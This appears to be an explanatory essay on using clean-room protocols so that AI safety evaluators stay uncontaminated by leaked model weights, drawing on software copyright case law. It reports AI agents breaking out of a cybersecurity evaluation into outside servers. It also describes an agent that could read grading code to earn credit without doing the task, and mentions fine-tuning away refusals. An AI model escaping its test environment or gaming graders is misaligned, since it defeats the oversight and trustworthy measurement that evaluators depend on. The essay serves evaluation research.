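# Clean-Room Protocols for Leaked Model Weights: Can Two Separate Teams Keep Safety Evaluators Uncontaminated?

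## How could leaked model weights contaminate a safety evaluation?

In a clean room, people who have seen an original product pass only a reviewed description of it to people who have not. Software companies have used this procedure to build compatible products without copying anyone's code. The same separation might help people who test AI systems for danger. Model weights, source code and internal documents sometimes leak from the companies that own them. An evaluator who looks at this material learns things that outside testers rarely can, but may also spoil the evaluation. In a two-team arrangement, an examining team would handle the leaked material and describe what the system does. An evaluating team, which never sees the material, would then design and run the tests from that description. Whether this could work depends on how the material would spoil the evaluation, which can happen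 in several ways.

### Weights, evaluations and access

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the learned numbers that the layers use in this arithmetic. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the predictions slightly better.

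A model can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full set of weights. The architecture determines the form of f, and engineers can describe it in a few pages. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and knows the architecture can run, alter and inspect the model without help from the company that trained it.

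A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do harm or tends to. The evaluator assembles test items (questions, or longer tasks such as breaking into a practice network), runs the model on them, and scores the responses by some rule. The evaluator then infers from this sample how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and that inference is easy to invalidate.

With black-box access, the evaluator chooses the input x and sees only the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats this as the minimum access an informative audit requires. Its advantages are that the evaluator needs no theory of the model's internals, can repeat queries easily, and gets results that match how the system behaves in practice.

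White-box access adds the weights θ, the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the model as it processes an input), and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if any weight or input changed a little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than outputs. Suppose a model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A black-box evaluator can try other wordings, but cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. A white-box evaluator can use gradients to search for an input that breaks the refusal, look in the activations for traces of the knowledge, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples of compliance and then ask again.

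Fine-tuning matters most after a leak, because thieves can do it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but its points about the file also apply to a stolen one. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and, with enough data and effort, train away any model's refusals. Nobody can recall the copies. An evaluator who holds the leaked file can therefore measure what the thieves could get out of it, which is hard to do without the weights. However, the company's public service may include filters and monitoring that the file lacks, so an alarming result on the weights alone can overstate the danger of the service.

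### What has leaked so far

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, on March 3, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The leak included the weights for all four sizes of the model. Users soon ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip and the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

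The file that circulated as "miqu" in January 2024 also contained model weights, but at first nobody could say whose they were. VentureBeat reported that some users guessed the French company Mistral had covertly leaked its own new model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Quantising stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file and can slightly change the model's behaviour. A watermark helps an owner recognise a copy. The Decoder reported that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2.

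Anthropic's leak of March 2026 exposed documents but no model weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. Its publishing software made uploads public unless a user changed the setting, and Anthropic blamed human error. One file was a draft blog post that announced a model called Claude Mythos, made claims about its abilities and described how Anthropic planned to release it. Readers of the draft learned what the company believed about Mythos but could not run the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally released source code for its programming tool Claude Code days later, again without any model weights.

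As of early December 2026, no developer of a leading closed model has publicly confirmed a leak of its weights, though some incidents could be mistaken for one. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had gained access to the model, reportedly by guessing where it was located. Access to a running model lets people query it but does not by itself give them the weights. In September, three US agencies accused six China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which can copy abilities without transferring the original weights.

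One outright claim of a leak appears on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a listing titled *numbat*, an anonymous uploader, burner22, offers what purports to be an unreleased Anthropic model, saved shortly before the end of its main training run. The evidence is thin. The uploader says the codename "numbat" comes from the Claude Code leak, where anyone could have read it. The architecture is said to be what one would expect of such a model, and the stated sizes are consistent, since about 14 trillion weights at roughly four and a half bits each come to the 7.7 terabytes on the label. A careful forger would have got all of this right too. The list of files includes one part out of 772, and the uploader declines to add anything about how the material was obtained. None of this proves the listing is fake, but it remains an allegation until Anthropic or an independent examiner ties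 the numbers to a known Claude model.

### Four kinds of contamination

Leaked material contaminates an evaluation if it makes the evaluation unlawful to use, impossible to trace, biased or statistically invalid. Each of these faults can occur without the others.

Legal contamination arises when the evaluator had no right to use the material. Meta gave researchers LLaMA under a noncommercial licence and, after the leak, filed takedown requests against sites that hosted copies. A consultancy might download the leaked file, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and sell a client a report on the results. It would not have Meta's approval, and the licence would prohibit the commercial use anyway. A cautious client or regulator may reject the report even if its findings are accurate. The restriction can also apply to later work based on the material. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA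 into a model named Alpaca, and according to *Runaway LLaMA* they withheld its weights during discussions with Meta.

An evaluation has a provenance problem when nobody can show where a finding came from. People were testing miqu and publishing the scores before Mensch spoke up. The Decoder reported that in most of those early tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model. The scores belonged to a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, but a reader could easily have taken them as news about an important new one. The measurements may have been sound, but only a small circle of people knew which model had been tested.

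The same problem can arise with an idea. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain phrasing defeats a model's refusals, after weeks of probing the public service and an evening reading a leaked internal document. She may not know where the phrasing came from. Only a provenance record, a dated log of who saw what and where each test originated, could settle the question, and she would have had to start keeping it before that evening.

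Contamination of judgement is harder to detect, because it can happen without the evaluator breaking a rule or losing track of anything. Nolan reported that Anthropic's leaked draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Suppose an evaluator reads that and later gets authorised access to the model. She spends most of her hours on hacking tasks and few on biology or persuasion. When an attempted break-in half succeeds, she marks it as a near miss by a formidable system, though she would have marked the same transcript from a weaker model as a failure. Her report then agrees with Anthropic's claim, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the claim influenced both her choice of tests and her scoring.

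The draft was also unfinished publicity. Anthropic called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication". Two versions of the post later surfaced, identical except that one named the model Mythos and the other Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). An evaluator who saw both might have looked for two models. Evaluators who never opened the data store could still have been influenced by following the news, because Fortune published the main claims on March 26.

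A tip that points towards a real danger makes a search more efficient, and a developer may well brief its authorised evaluators on its concerns. But a tip does damage when the evaluator presents her result as an independent check on the developer, or when readers assume that the areas she neglected are safe.

Statistical contamination occurs when someone sees results on a set of items and then uses those results to decide which items count. Take a team that compares a leaked model with its predecessor on 20 separate sets of prompts, and suppose that the two models are in truth equally safe on every set. At the usual threshold, each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference by luck. If the sets are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

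1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the team now reports only the set that showed a difference, using the answers it already has, readers will assume a 5 per cent risk of false alarm, when the real risk was nearly two in three. Repeating that one comparison with fresh prompts would bring the risk back to 5 per cent, so it matters whether a team supports a finding with the same items that suggested it.

The early tests of miqu could have led to this mistake. Besides comparisons with Mixtral, The Decoder mentioned some tests in which miqu outperformed the strongest version of Mistral Medium, and one benchmark on which only GPT-4 did better. A headline based on that benchmark alone would have been accurate but misleading.

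Researchers also make this error with data they have every right to use, but a leaked file makes it easier to commit and harder to catch. Whoever holds the file can query the model as often as their hardware allows, and the developer has no account to suspend and no log of the queries. Casper and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can centrally monitor a model whose weights are in general circulation. Readers of an evaluation therefore cannot count the attempts its authors left out.

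### When test material reaches the model

Leaked weights contaminate a safety evaluation when information from the model reaches the people who test it. Machine-learning researchers usually use "contamination" to mean the reverse: test questions or answers reach the model, typically through its training data, so that a high score reflects prior exposure.

A capable model may also be able to reach test material on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's servers. They also breached OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. On July 19, they identified a recently disclosed vulnerability in a Linux machine underneath their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

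Systems that run evaluations may also hold the grading code that decides which answers earn credit. An agent that got into such a system and read the code could tailor its answers to earn credit without doing the task, and its score would then be poor evidence of its ability. Separating the examining team from the evaluating team would not prevent this, because the evaluators would not have seen anything they shouldn't. The defences are securing the machines, keeping the test material secret and replacing it once it leaks.

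An evaluation can hide a model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer while a test runs. A double-blind test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this, according to an August 2026 report by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), summarised in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a suite of safety tests. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights entered a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of computer hardware, after both parties had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. But the arrangement needs a willing developer, and after a leak the evaluator may not have one.

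A protocol for leaked material may prevent one kind of contamination but not another. Strictly separating two teams could stop internal documents from influencing the evaluators' judgement, but the evaluators could still receive a description written by someone who had no right to read those documents. A researcher with Meta's approval to use LLaMA had no legal problem, but could still have chosen the prompts after seeing the answers. Any claim that separation keeps evaluators uncontaminated therefore needs separate evidence on law, provenance, judgement and statistics.

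## How does a two-team clean room work, and what does it prove?

The clean room grew out of a narrow problem in copyright law. Copyright protects how a computer program is written, but competitors may write another program that does the same job. A competitor that does so may later have to convince a court that its programmers did not copy the original, which is difficult if they had it in front of them as they worked. Keeping the two teams apart gives the company evidence to show the court.

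### From IBM's BIOS to Phoenix's

Makers of IBM-compatible computers ran into this problem in the early 1980s. Every IBM PC contained a BIOS, a small built-in program that started the machine and let other software use the keyboard, screen and disks. A compatible computer needed a BIOS that responded to software in the same way. IBM accused several manufacturers, including Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer, of copying its code, and they had to rewrite their BIOSes.

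Phoenix Technologies wanted a BIOS that it could license to any manufacturer. Its examining team studied IBM's BIOS, about 8 kilobytes of code, and wrote a functional description of everything it did, as completely as possible without using any of the code. For example, the team might write that when a program asks for the next keystroke, the BIOS waits for one and then puts the key's number in a particular place. The number and the place must match IBM's exactly because existing software depends on them. The description omits how IBM's programmers arranged the instructions that fetch the keystroke, because that arrangement doesn't affect the software.

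In the usual procedure, a reviewer, often a lawyer, then checks the description for copyrighted material. Phoenix gave its description to programmers who had never seen IBM's code, and they wrote a new BIOS that matched it. When Phoenix announced in July 1984 that it was licensing the BIOS, it stressed that the programmer who wrote the code had worked with a different chip and had no previous experience with Intel microprocessors, the kind used in the IBM PC. An Intel specialist would probably have made faster progress at the start, but would have had more trouble showing that he had never seen IBM's code.

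Lawyers now use the procedure for trade secrets as well as copyright. The Sedona Conference (2025), in its draft *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms*, calls the two separated groups the dirty team and the clean team. A manager chooses the participants and usually keeps anyone who may have seen the protected material off the clean team. A monitor may also read everything that enters the clean room, and can later attest that none of it contained protected information. A court may scrutinize the choice of monitor, so the Conference suggests that some companies hire an outsider with no stake in the product.

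### Where the wall stands

A clean room separates the people who have seen the original from those who build the new product, and the first group passes a description to the second. The same people usually take the code apart and document it, although some descriptions of the clean room assign those jobs to people on opposite sides of the wall. Phoenix's examining team both studied and described IBM's BIOS, and in the Sedona Conference's scheme the dirty team writes the functional specification.

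The description is therefore the most likely route for contamination. An engineer who has spent weeks studying someone else's code may unknowingly describe a task's steps in the same order as the original or reuse its name for a routine. A reviewer who has not studied the code may not recognise what was copied.

A stricter arrangement would also divide the examining team. One engineer would disassemble the program, translating the zeros and ones that a computer runs into instructions that a programmer can read. That engineer would then explain the findings to a documenter, who would write the functional description without looking at the code. The split achieves nothing if the documenter reads the disassembled code, because the documenter has then seen the original too.

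A documenter who never sees the code can accidentally repeat its wording only where the engineer has already repeated it. Details the engineer never mentions, such as table layouts or routine names, don't reach the documenter. Suppose each of them, working alone, would miss one in ten of the phrases that should be kept out. If their lapses are independent, only one such phrase in a hundred reaches the builders. In practice the documenter would catch fewer than nine in ten, because it is hard to recognise a borrowed phrase without knowing the original.

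Facts still get through when more people retell them. If a routine tries the disk three times before giving up, and other software relies on this, the engineer has to report it and the documenter has to write it down. The engineer also decides what is worth reporting, and a documenter who cannot open the code cannot notice a bias or an omission. Each retelling can also introduce mistakes. If each preserves 95 per cent of the details, two preserve about 90 per cent.

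Trade secret law protects information itself, not just its wording. The Sedona Conference describes a specification that neither contains protected information nor derives from it. A company can require its dirty team to link every item in the specification to public information or to know-how the company had already documented. Adding another person to the chain is no substitute for this, because rewording a secret doesn't remove its protection.

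Facts would also sway a safety evaluator. Anthropic's leaked claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities is about what a model does, which is what a functional description is meant to contain. A reviewer checking only for copied wording could rephrase the claim and let it through, and the evaluating team would then start with the same expectation as someone who had read the leaked draft. A reviewer for safety evaluations would therefore have to withhold some true and useful statements that a software reviewer would pass.

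### Similarity without access

A company that has kept its builders from accessing the original code can argue that they could not have copied it. Any resemblance must then come from chance, from programmers with similar training choosing the same solution, or from the task itself, which may leave only a few sensible ways to write a routine. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the builders had no access, so the company needs a provenance record.

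A US trial court first accepted clean-room evidence in *NEC v. Intel*, where the clean room had an unusual role. In March 1984, the Japanese company NEC launched the V20, a processor that could replace Intel's 8088 in an IBM PC and run the same programs (Babbage, *Intel vs NEC*, 2023). Both chips contained microcode, an internal program that directs the circuits as they carry out each instruction. Intel claimed that NEC had derived its microcode from Intel's.

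NEC was in an awkward position because Hiroaki Kaneko, who had worked on the V20's microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. The two programs differed in many ways, including instruction length, but handled a hardware bug the same way. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel also pointed to similar errors in both. NEC answered that any similarities resulted from the constraints the hardware placed on the programming.

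In August 1986, while NEC was waiting for a verdict, its American lawyers brought in Gary Davidian, a microcode specialist with no prior exposure to Intel's designs. Another engineer studied the Intel chips and wrote a specification, and a firewall kept Davidian from seeing Intel's microcode. He worked at home with a software emulator of the V20, the chip's specifications and a set of tests that his code had to pass. NEC allowed six months and promised a bonus for every day he saved, and he finished in 15 days.

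NEC had wanted the new microcode as a replacement in case it lost the lawsuit, but the code was more useful as evidence. Davidian wrote it without having read Intel's microcode, yet the two were strikingly similar. It therefore served as a control experiment for NEC's earlier microcode, which also resembled Intel's but came from a team that included someone who had read Intel's code.

The experiment bears on how much a similarity S should count as evidence of copying, which depends on the ratio

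P(S | copying) / P(S | no copying).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying would produce a certain resemblance 90 per cent of the time. If an engineer working independently would produce it 1 per cent of the time, the resemblance favours copying by 90 to 1. If the independent figure is 60 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Before Davidian wrote his code, the court had to guess the independent figure from the two companies' arguments. His code gave the court some evidence for estimating it.

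NEC's clean room was a single trial with one engineer. Davidian wrote many routines, but they all reflected the same training and habits, so they do not count as independent trials. He also sent regular questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo while he worked, and an answer from somebody who knew Intel's microcode could have steered him towards it. Tech Monitor reported during the case that NEC considered the clean-room code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. In NEC's favour, Davidian could hardly imitate code he had never seen, and his bonus rewarded the quickest solution that passed the tests.

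Even a perfect control could not have shown that NEC's own engineers copied nothing, because Kaneko might have copied a routine that he would have written the same way anyway. The Computer History Museum therefore overstates the result in its catalogue entry for *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* (2019), which credits the clean-room code with "proving that NEC's microcode did not copy Intel's".

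NEC did not need to prove that much. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Judge Gray (1989) held that microcode can be copyrighted, but that an accused company may defend itself by showing that constraints limited the ways of expressing an idea. Davidian's microcode helped NEC show this. Gray called it "compelling evidence", according to Babbage, and ruled that NEC had not infringed. He also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice, so NEC would have won even without the clean room.

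*Computer Associates v. Altai* was in effect the same experiment with the opposite result. Altai hired Claude Arney, a programmer from its competitor Computer Associates. He brought source code for a program called ADAPTER, knowingly violating his employee agreements, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*. At Altai he wrote a similar program, OSCAR 3.4, and copied about 30 per cent of it from ADAPTER, according to Quimbee's *Computer Associates International v. Altai, Inc*. Altai did not then know how familiar Arney was with ADAPTER. After Computer Associates sued in 1988, Altai had the program rewritten as OSCAR 3.5, without Arney or anyone else who knew ADAPTER.

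The trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 over OSCAR 3.4 but found that OSCAR 3.5 was not substantially similar to ADAPTER. The Second Circuit (1992), the federal appeals court in New York, agreed. OSCAR 3.5 replaced OSCAR 3.4, so the job evidently did not require everything that Arney had copied. OSCAR 3.5 and ADAPTER may still have shared some elements, because the court discounted those that function dictates before it compared the rest. Altai still owed the money for OSCAR 3.4, because keeping Arney away from the new version could not undo his taking the code.

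### What the wall leaves open

A clean room is a defence against an accusation of copying, but not against a patent claim, because a patent's owner can enforce it even against someone who invented the same thing independently. NEC avoided this problem because it had a patent cross-licensing agreement with Intel from 1976, but the agreement did not cover copyright in the microcode.

The law does not require a clean room either. NEC won with microcode that Kaneko had helped to develop and used Davidian's in only a small number of chips, although Tech Monitor concluded from Gray's ruling that the maker of a compatible chip would probably have to show that its engineers had no access to the original code. The Sedona Conference says that US trade-secret law does not generally oblige a company to use a clean room to show that it took nothing. It adds that a company can follow all its recommendations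 and still end up with an ineffective clean room.

The description can fail even when everyone means well, as it did for the game company Accolade. According to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Accolade had no licence from Sega and bought a Sega Genesis console and three game cartridges. Its engineers disassembled the games, annotated printouts of the code and experimented with modified versions. They then wrote a manual on what a game needed to run on the console, and Accolade used it to adapt its own games. The employees who wrote the manual said that it at first contained functional descriptions and none of Sega's code.

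Sega then showed a new version of the console, which would not run Accolade's game. The engineers had already noticed that every Sega game contained a short piece of code with no identifiable function. They added it to the manual as a standard component for all of Accolade's games. It took up about 20 to 25 bytes, in games of at least 500,000 bytes. The new console ran games that contained the code, but it also displayed a message that Sega had produced or licensed them. Accolade said that it learned of the message only after the console had gone on sale. A programmer apparently put the code in the wrong place in *Onslaught*, and the game did not work on the new console.

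Separating the two teams would not have prevented either mistake. The engineers who had studied Sega's games put something into the manual that they only partly understood, and programmers working from the manual alone could not have known what else it did. An evaluating team would depend on its functional description in the same way.

Sega sued, and the trial judge suggested that Accolade could have avoided the copyright claim by programming in a clean room. Reinhardt called that finding clearly erroneous. Programmers in a clean room work from functional specifications, and somebody would still have had to disassemble Sega's games to write those specifications. The printouts and computer files that Accolade's engineers made were legally copies, and they could infringe Sega's copyright even if the finished games did not. Keeping the two teams apart can help to defend the finished product,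 but the examining team needs a separate defence for its own copying.

Accolade argued that its copying was fair use, an exception to copyright. US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Accolade had copied entire programs, which counted slightly against it, but Reinhardt found that the other three factors favoured Accolade. He held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas and functions in a program and the copier has a legitimate reason to want them. Sega could still sue over the finished games.

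The same appeals court returned to the question in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix had written software that imitated Sony's PlayStation console, and its engineers had studied the PlayStation's BIOS directly. The opinion, quoted at length in Digital Law Online's *Reverse Engineering Of Software*, shows that they disassembled the BIOS and also ran it in an emulated environment to observe what it did. Popular accounts tend to mention only the disassembly. Each time an engineer started a computer, it loaded another copy of the BIOS into memory. Sony argued that many of these copies were unnecessary, because a complete disassembly would have required fewer. The court declined to make fair use depend on whether the engineers had left their computers on, because its test in Sega's case concerned whether the method was necessary, not how many times they used it.

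Accolade and Connectix had both lawfully bought the products they studied. Between the two rulings, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made an exception for people who break through technical protections to make programs work together, but only if they have "lawfully obtained the right to use a copy". In *Atari v. Nintendo*, decided shortly before Sega's case, another appeals court also approved of reverse engineering by people in rightful possession of a copy, but held that Atari had tainted its fair use claim with source code it had improperly obtained from the Copyright Office, according to *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*.

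## Can a clean room start from leaked material?

Unlike Accolade and Connectix, an examining team that downloads stolen weights has no lawful copy to study. Since the 1990s, programmers who rebuild other companies' systems have had to decide how to handle leaks. Most of their projects exclude all leaked material, including some that use a clean room for software they can lawfully obtain.

### What reverse engineers do with leaks

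An emulator imitates a games console so that an ordinary computer can run its games. Its developers have to work out how the console behaves, and for the Nintendo 64 they could have looked up many of the answers in leaked files. In 1999, source files for Project Reality, the Silicon Graphics design on which the console was based, leaked from the company and became known as the Oman Archive. In 2020 a larger collection of Nintendo files appeared, apparently from the servers of a small contractor, BroadOn. It contained the full source code of an operating system inside the later Wii console and hardware designs for a Chinese version of the Nintendo 64.

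Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, called the new files toxic for emulator developers, who had already avoided the Oman Archive for two decades. At best, it suggested, someone who did not work on emulators could use the files to judge how close the reverse engineers had come. That person would have to keep the results private, because a list of an emulator's errors also partly describes the original console.

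Dolphin, an emulator for the GameCube and Wii consoles, has one of the strictest rules. It asks anyone who has looked at leaked materials, or has signed a non-disclosure agreement covering these consoles, to contribute no code "at all". The project concedes that it could legally accept such a person's work on unrelated parts, but it refuses because its reviewers would have much more to check and its legal risk would grow. The rule was still in Dolphin's contributor guide in 2026.

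Asahi Linux brings Linux to Apple's Mac computers, so its developers have to discover how undocumented hardware works. Its *Copyright policy* sets tighter rules for riskier methods. Contributors may probe the hardware and use whatever they learn. They may also run Apple's own system and record what it sends to the hardware, as long as they do not copy large blocks of code that pass through. Disassembling Apple's published programs is riskier. Apart from a few trusted developers, anyone who does so may contribute to that part of the system only by documenting the hardware, and somebody else must write the code. They must discuss the disassembly only in designated chat channels, which other contributors can avoid, and must not paste disassembled code even there.

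For Apple's graphics drivers, Asahi forbids disassembly even if a different person would write the new code. Recording the data the drivers send works well enough, so disassembly would add needless risk. These drivers also tend to contain more original programming than the code closest to the hardware, so someone documenting them could copy more by accident.

Asahi Linux does not allow leaked material even through its documentation route. It "absolutely forbids" the use of copyrighted material that is not available to the public, including leaked software in any form, unreleased documents and restricted test versions, whether they come from Apple or anyone else. Asahi therefore uses two separate people to manage the risk of copying from a program that both could lawfully have, not to make up for the lack of a lawful copy.

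Wine, which runs Windows programs on other operating systems, avoids even the first half of a clean room, in which one team studies the original code. Wine's *Clean Room Guidelines* tell contributors not to disassemble Microsoft's code or look at its source, even where Microsoft has published it, unless the licence is compatible with Wine's. Contributors should instead write test programs to find out what Windows functions do. *Allowed reverse engineering methods* (Pluciński, 2010) quotes an earlier version of the rules that named leaked source explicitly, with a note that Wine was following advice from the Software Freedom Law Center. When a prospective contributor asked whether having seen Windows source mattered, Wine's leader, Alexandre Julliard, replied, "We can't afford to take any risks in that area" (*Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, 2007). In practice, though, Wine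 lets people who have seen the source of certain components work on other parts if they declare it on the mailing list.

ReactOS, a free operating system compatible with Windows, tried a similar compromise. In January 2006 Steven Edwards, a developer on both projects, announced on the ReactOS mailing list that four of its developers had seen leaked Windows source before they joined. Each had privately told the project which sections they had seen. The project barred them from writing ReactOS's versions of the files they had read, but let them work on the rest. Edwards thought the leaks had spread too widely for Microsoft to claim that the code was still a trade secret, though he accepted that its copyright still applied.

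Robert Shearman objected on the ReactOS list that nobody had a record of what the four had seen. If their work happened to resemble Windows, a court might treat the coincidence as copying. He wanted to ban them from the project. Edwards answered that a lawyer had in effect given the same advice, but that he could not tell a 15-year-old who had found the code on a file-sharing network never to write free software again.

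ReactOS suspended development on January 27 to review about 3 million lines of code, according to Feller's *ReactOS suspends development for source code review*. It planned to rewrite any code that had not come through a US-style clean room. Aleksey Bragin, the project's leader, later said in an interview that the audit had found no suspicious or illegal code, with 3 per cent still unchecked. A reader of OSnews, which covered the interview, flatly disagreed. Such an audit is limited in what it can find, because anyone who knew the leaked source well enough to recognise a copied passage could no longer work on the matching part of ReactOS.

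ReactOS eventually gave up the compromise. *Add a legal notice about WRK* (Rechitskiy, 2020) added a warning to the project's README that it would accept no contributions from anyone who had seen proprietary Windows source, leaked or not. Doubts about ReactOS have outlasted the audit, and Wine still tells its contributors not to look at ReactOS code because much of it was developed using methods that Wine does not accept.

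These rules come from volunteer projects that cannot afford a lawsuit, so they are better evidence of caution than of what the law forbids. The projects also don't need leaks, because anyone can buy a console or a copy of Windows and test it. Safety evaluators may have no other way to test an unreleased model, which gives them a stronger reason to want a clean room that starts from leaked files.

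### The case for using a second team

Several Hackaday readers thought the website had been too cautious. One argued that a clean room can use leaked source code if the developers have no direct contact with it. Someone outside the development team would study the files and document how the system works without reproducing them. The reader wrote that copyright protects the files but not the architecture or principle.

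US copyright law solidly supports this argument. It does not protect any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation, however an author describes it. A fact about a program is therefore not copyrighted, even if the person who wrote it down had no right to the program.

The argument works even better for safety evaluators than for emulator developers. An emulator does the same job as the console, so parts of its code may resemble the console's. Test questions and a report on the answers look nothing like a file of weights. If an examining team reports that a model's refusals fail when a request switches language halfway through, the evaluating team can write its own requests of that kind without reproducing any part of the model.

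The leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 prompted a bolder version of the claim. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* reports that a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, the software writer Gergely Orosz said that because the new version was in Python, it violated no copyright and Anthropic could not have it taken down. But a translation can copy a program's structure even if it repeats none of the original code.

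However careful the second team is, the examining team is still exposed to liability, because someone has to obtain and copy the leaked files. Another Hackaday reader suggested that an "enterprising individual" could get round this by using the leaked source to write a complete specification of the Nintendo 64 and publishing it anonymously, without mentioning the source or even naming the console. Nintendo could hold that person liable only if it could identify them and prove they had used the leak.

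This would protect the author by destroying the provenance record. The people who built from the specification could show that they had never opened the leaked files, but not that its author had kept Nintendo's expression out of it. No reviewer could compare the specification with the leaked files or question the author. Asahi requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work, and nobody could honestly certify that for code that might repeat passages from an anonymous specification.

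Safety evaluators also could not tell whether the description was true. A rival might describe a dangerous capability that does not exist, and a developer might leave out one that does. If the evaluators found nothing dangerous, they would not know whether the model was safe or the description was wrong.

### Atari's two copies

*Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (1992) is the closest precedent, because Atari studied both a lawful copy and an improper one. According to Judge Rader's opinion, Nintendo's console had a chip with a program, 10NES, that worked as a lock, and authorised game cartridges held a chip with the matching key. Atari first monitored the signals between the two chips. It then peeled the chips with chemicals and read their code under a microscope, but could not decipher enough of it to make its own key.

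In early 1988, Atari's lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for its copy of the source code. The lawyer said Atari needed it to defend against a lawsuit by Nintendo, but no such lawsuit existed. Atari's engineers used the code to correct mistakes in their transcription from the chips, and then wrote their own key program, the Rabbit.

Rader treated the chips and the source code differently. Atari rightfully possessed the chips, so copying their code as far as necessary to understand the ideas in it was fair use. Fair use did not cover the copy of the source code that Atari got from the Copyright Office, or any further copying from it, because "an individual must possess an authorized copy" to invoke the exception. Atari's work on the chips was fair use only to the extent that the source code had not tainted it.

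The Rabbit was written in a different programming language from 10NES and ran on a different processor, so the two programs differed line by line. Rader still found that Nintendo was likely to prove they were too similar, so Orosz's point about Python does not settle whether Claw-Code infringes. Some of the evidence was that the Rabbit contained equivalents of several instructions it did not need, which Nintendo had deleted from its key program in 1987. The court did not accept Atari's explanation that it had included them for future compatibility. Similarly, if an evaluation tested for a feature that existed only in a leaked version of a model, that could be evidence that its writers had used leaked material.

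An examining team that downloads stolen weights is in the same position as Atari when it obtained source code from the Copyright Office. If the weights have copyright, the download is an infringing copy unless the team finds another defence. Running the model makes more copies in the computer's memory. The evaluating team makes none of these copies, and it receives no protected expression if the description is purely factual. On copyright, then, the readers who defended a second team were right about the people who receive the description, but they had no good answer for the person who writes it.

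The precedent is limited because the court was only deciding whether to uphold a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc* lists the outcome as preliminary, mixed or remanded. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court also doubted that a copier's bad faith has any role in fair use. A researcher who studied stolen weights to warn the public could therefore argue for fair use more easily now than Atari could, since Atari wanted to sell games. But the researcher would still be asking a court to depart from Rader's statement about authorised copies.

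### Knowledge that comes through a thief

Trade secret law restricts the evaluating team more, because it protects information regardless of its wording. Under the federal definitions in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it is valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

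Suppose a thief steals the weights of an unreleased model and the developer's private list of phrasings that defeat the model's refusals, then posts everything on a forum. An examining team downloads the files, knowing they were stolen. Acquiring a trade secret with that knowledge is already misappropriation, even if the team never writes a description.

Suppose the examining team passes on the gist of the list in its own words, and the evaluating team builds tests from it without ever seeing the files. A person also misappropriates a secret by using it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that the knowledge was "derived from or through a person who had used improper means". Here the knowledge came from the thief, who used improper means, and reached the evaluators through the examining team. Evaluators who know they are taking part in a protocol for leaked weights can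 hardly deny having reason to know this.

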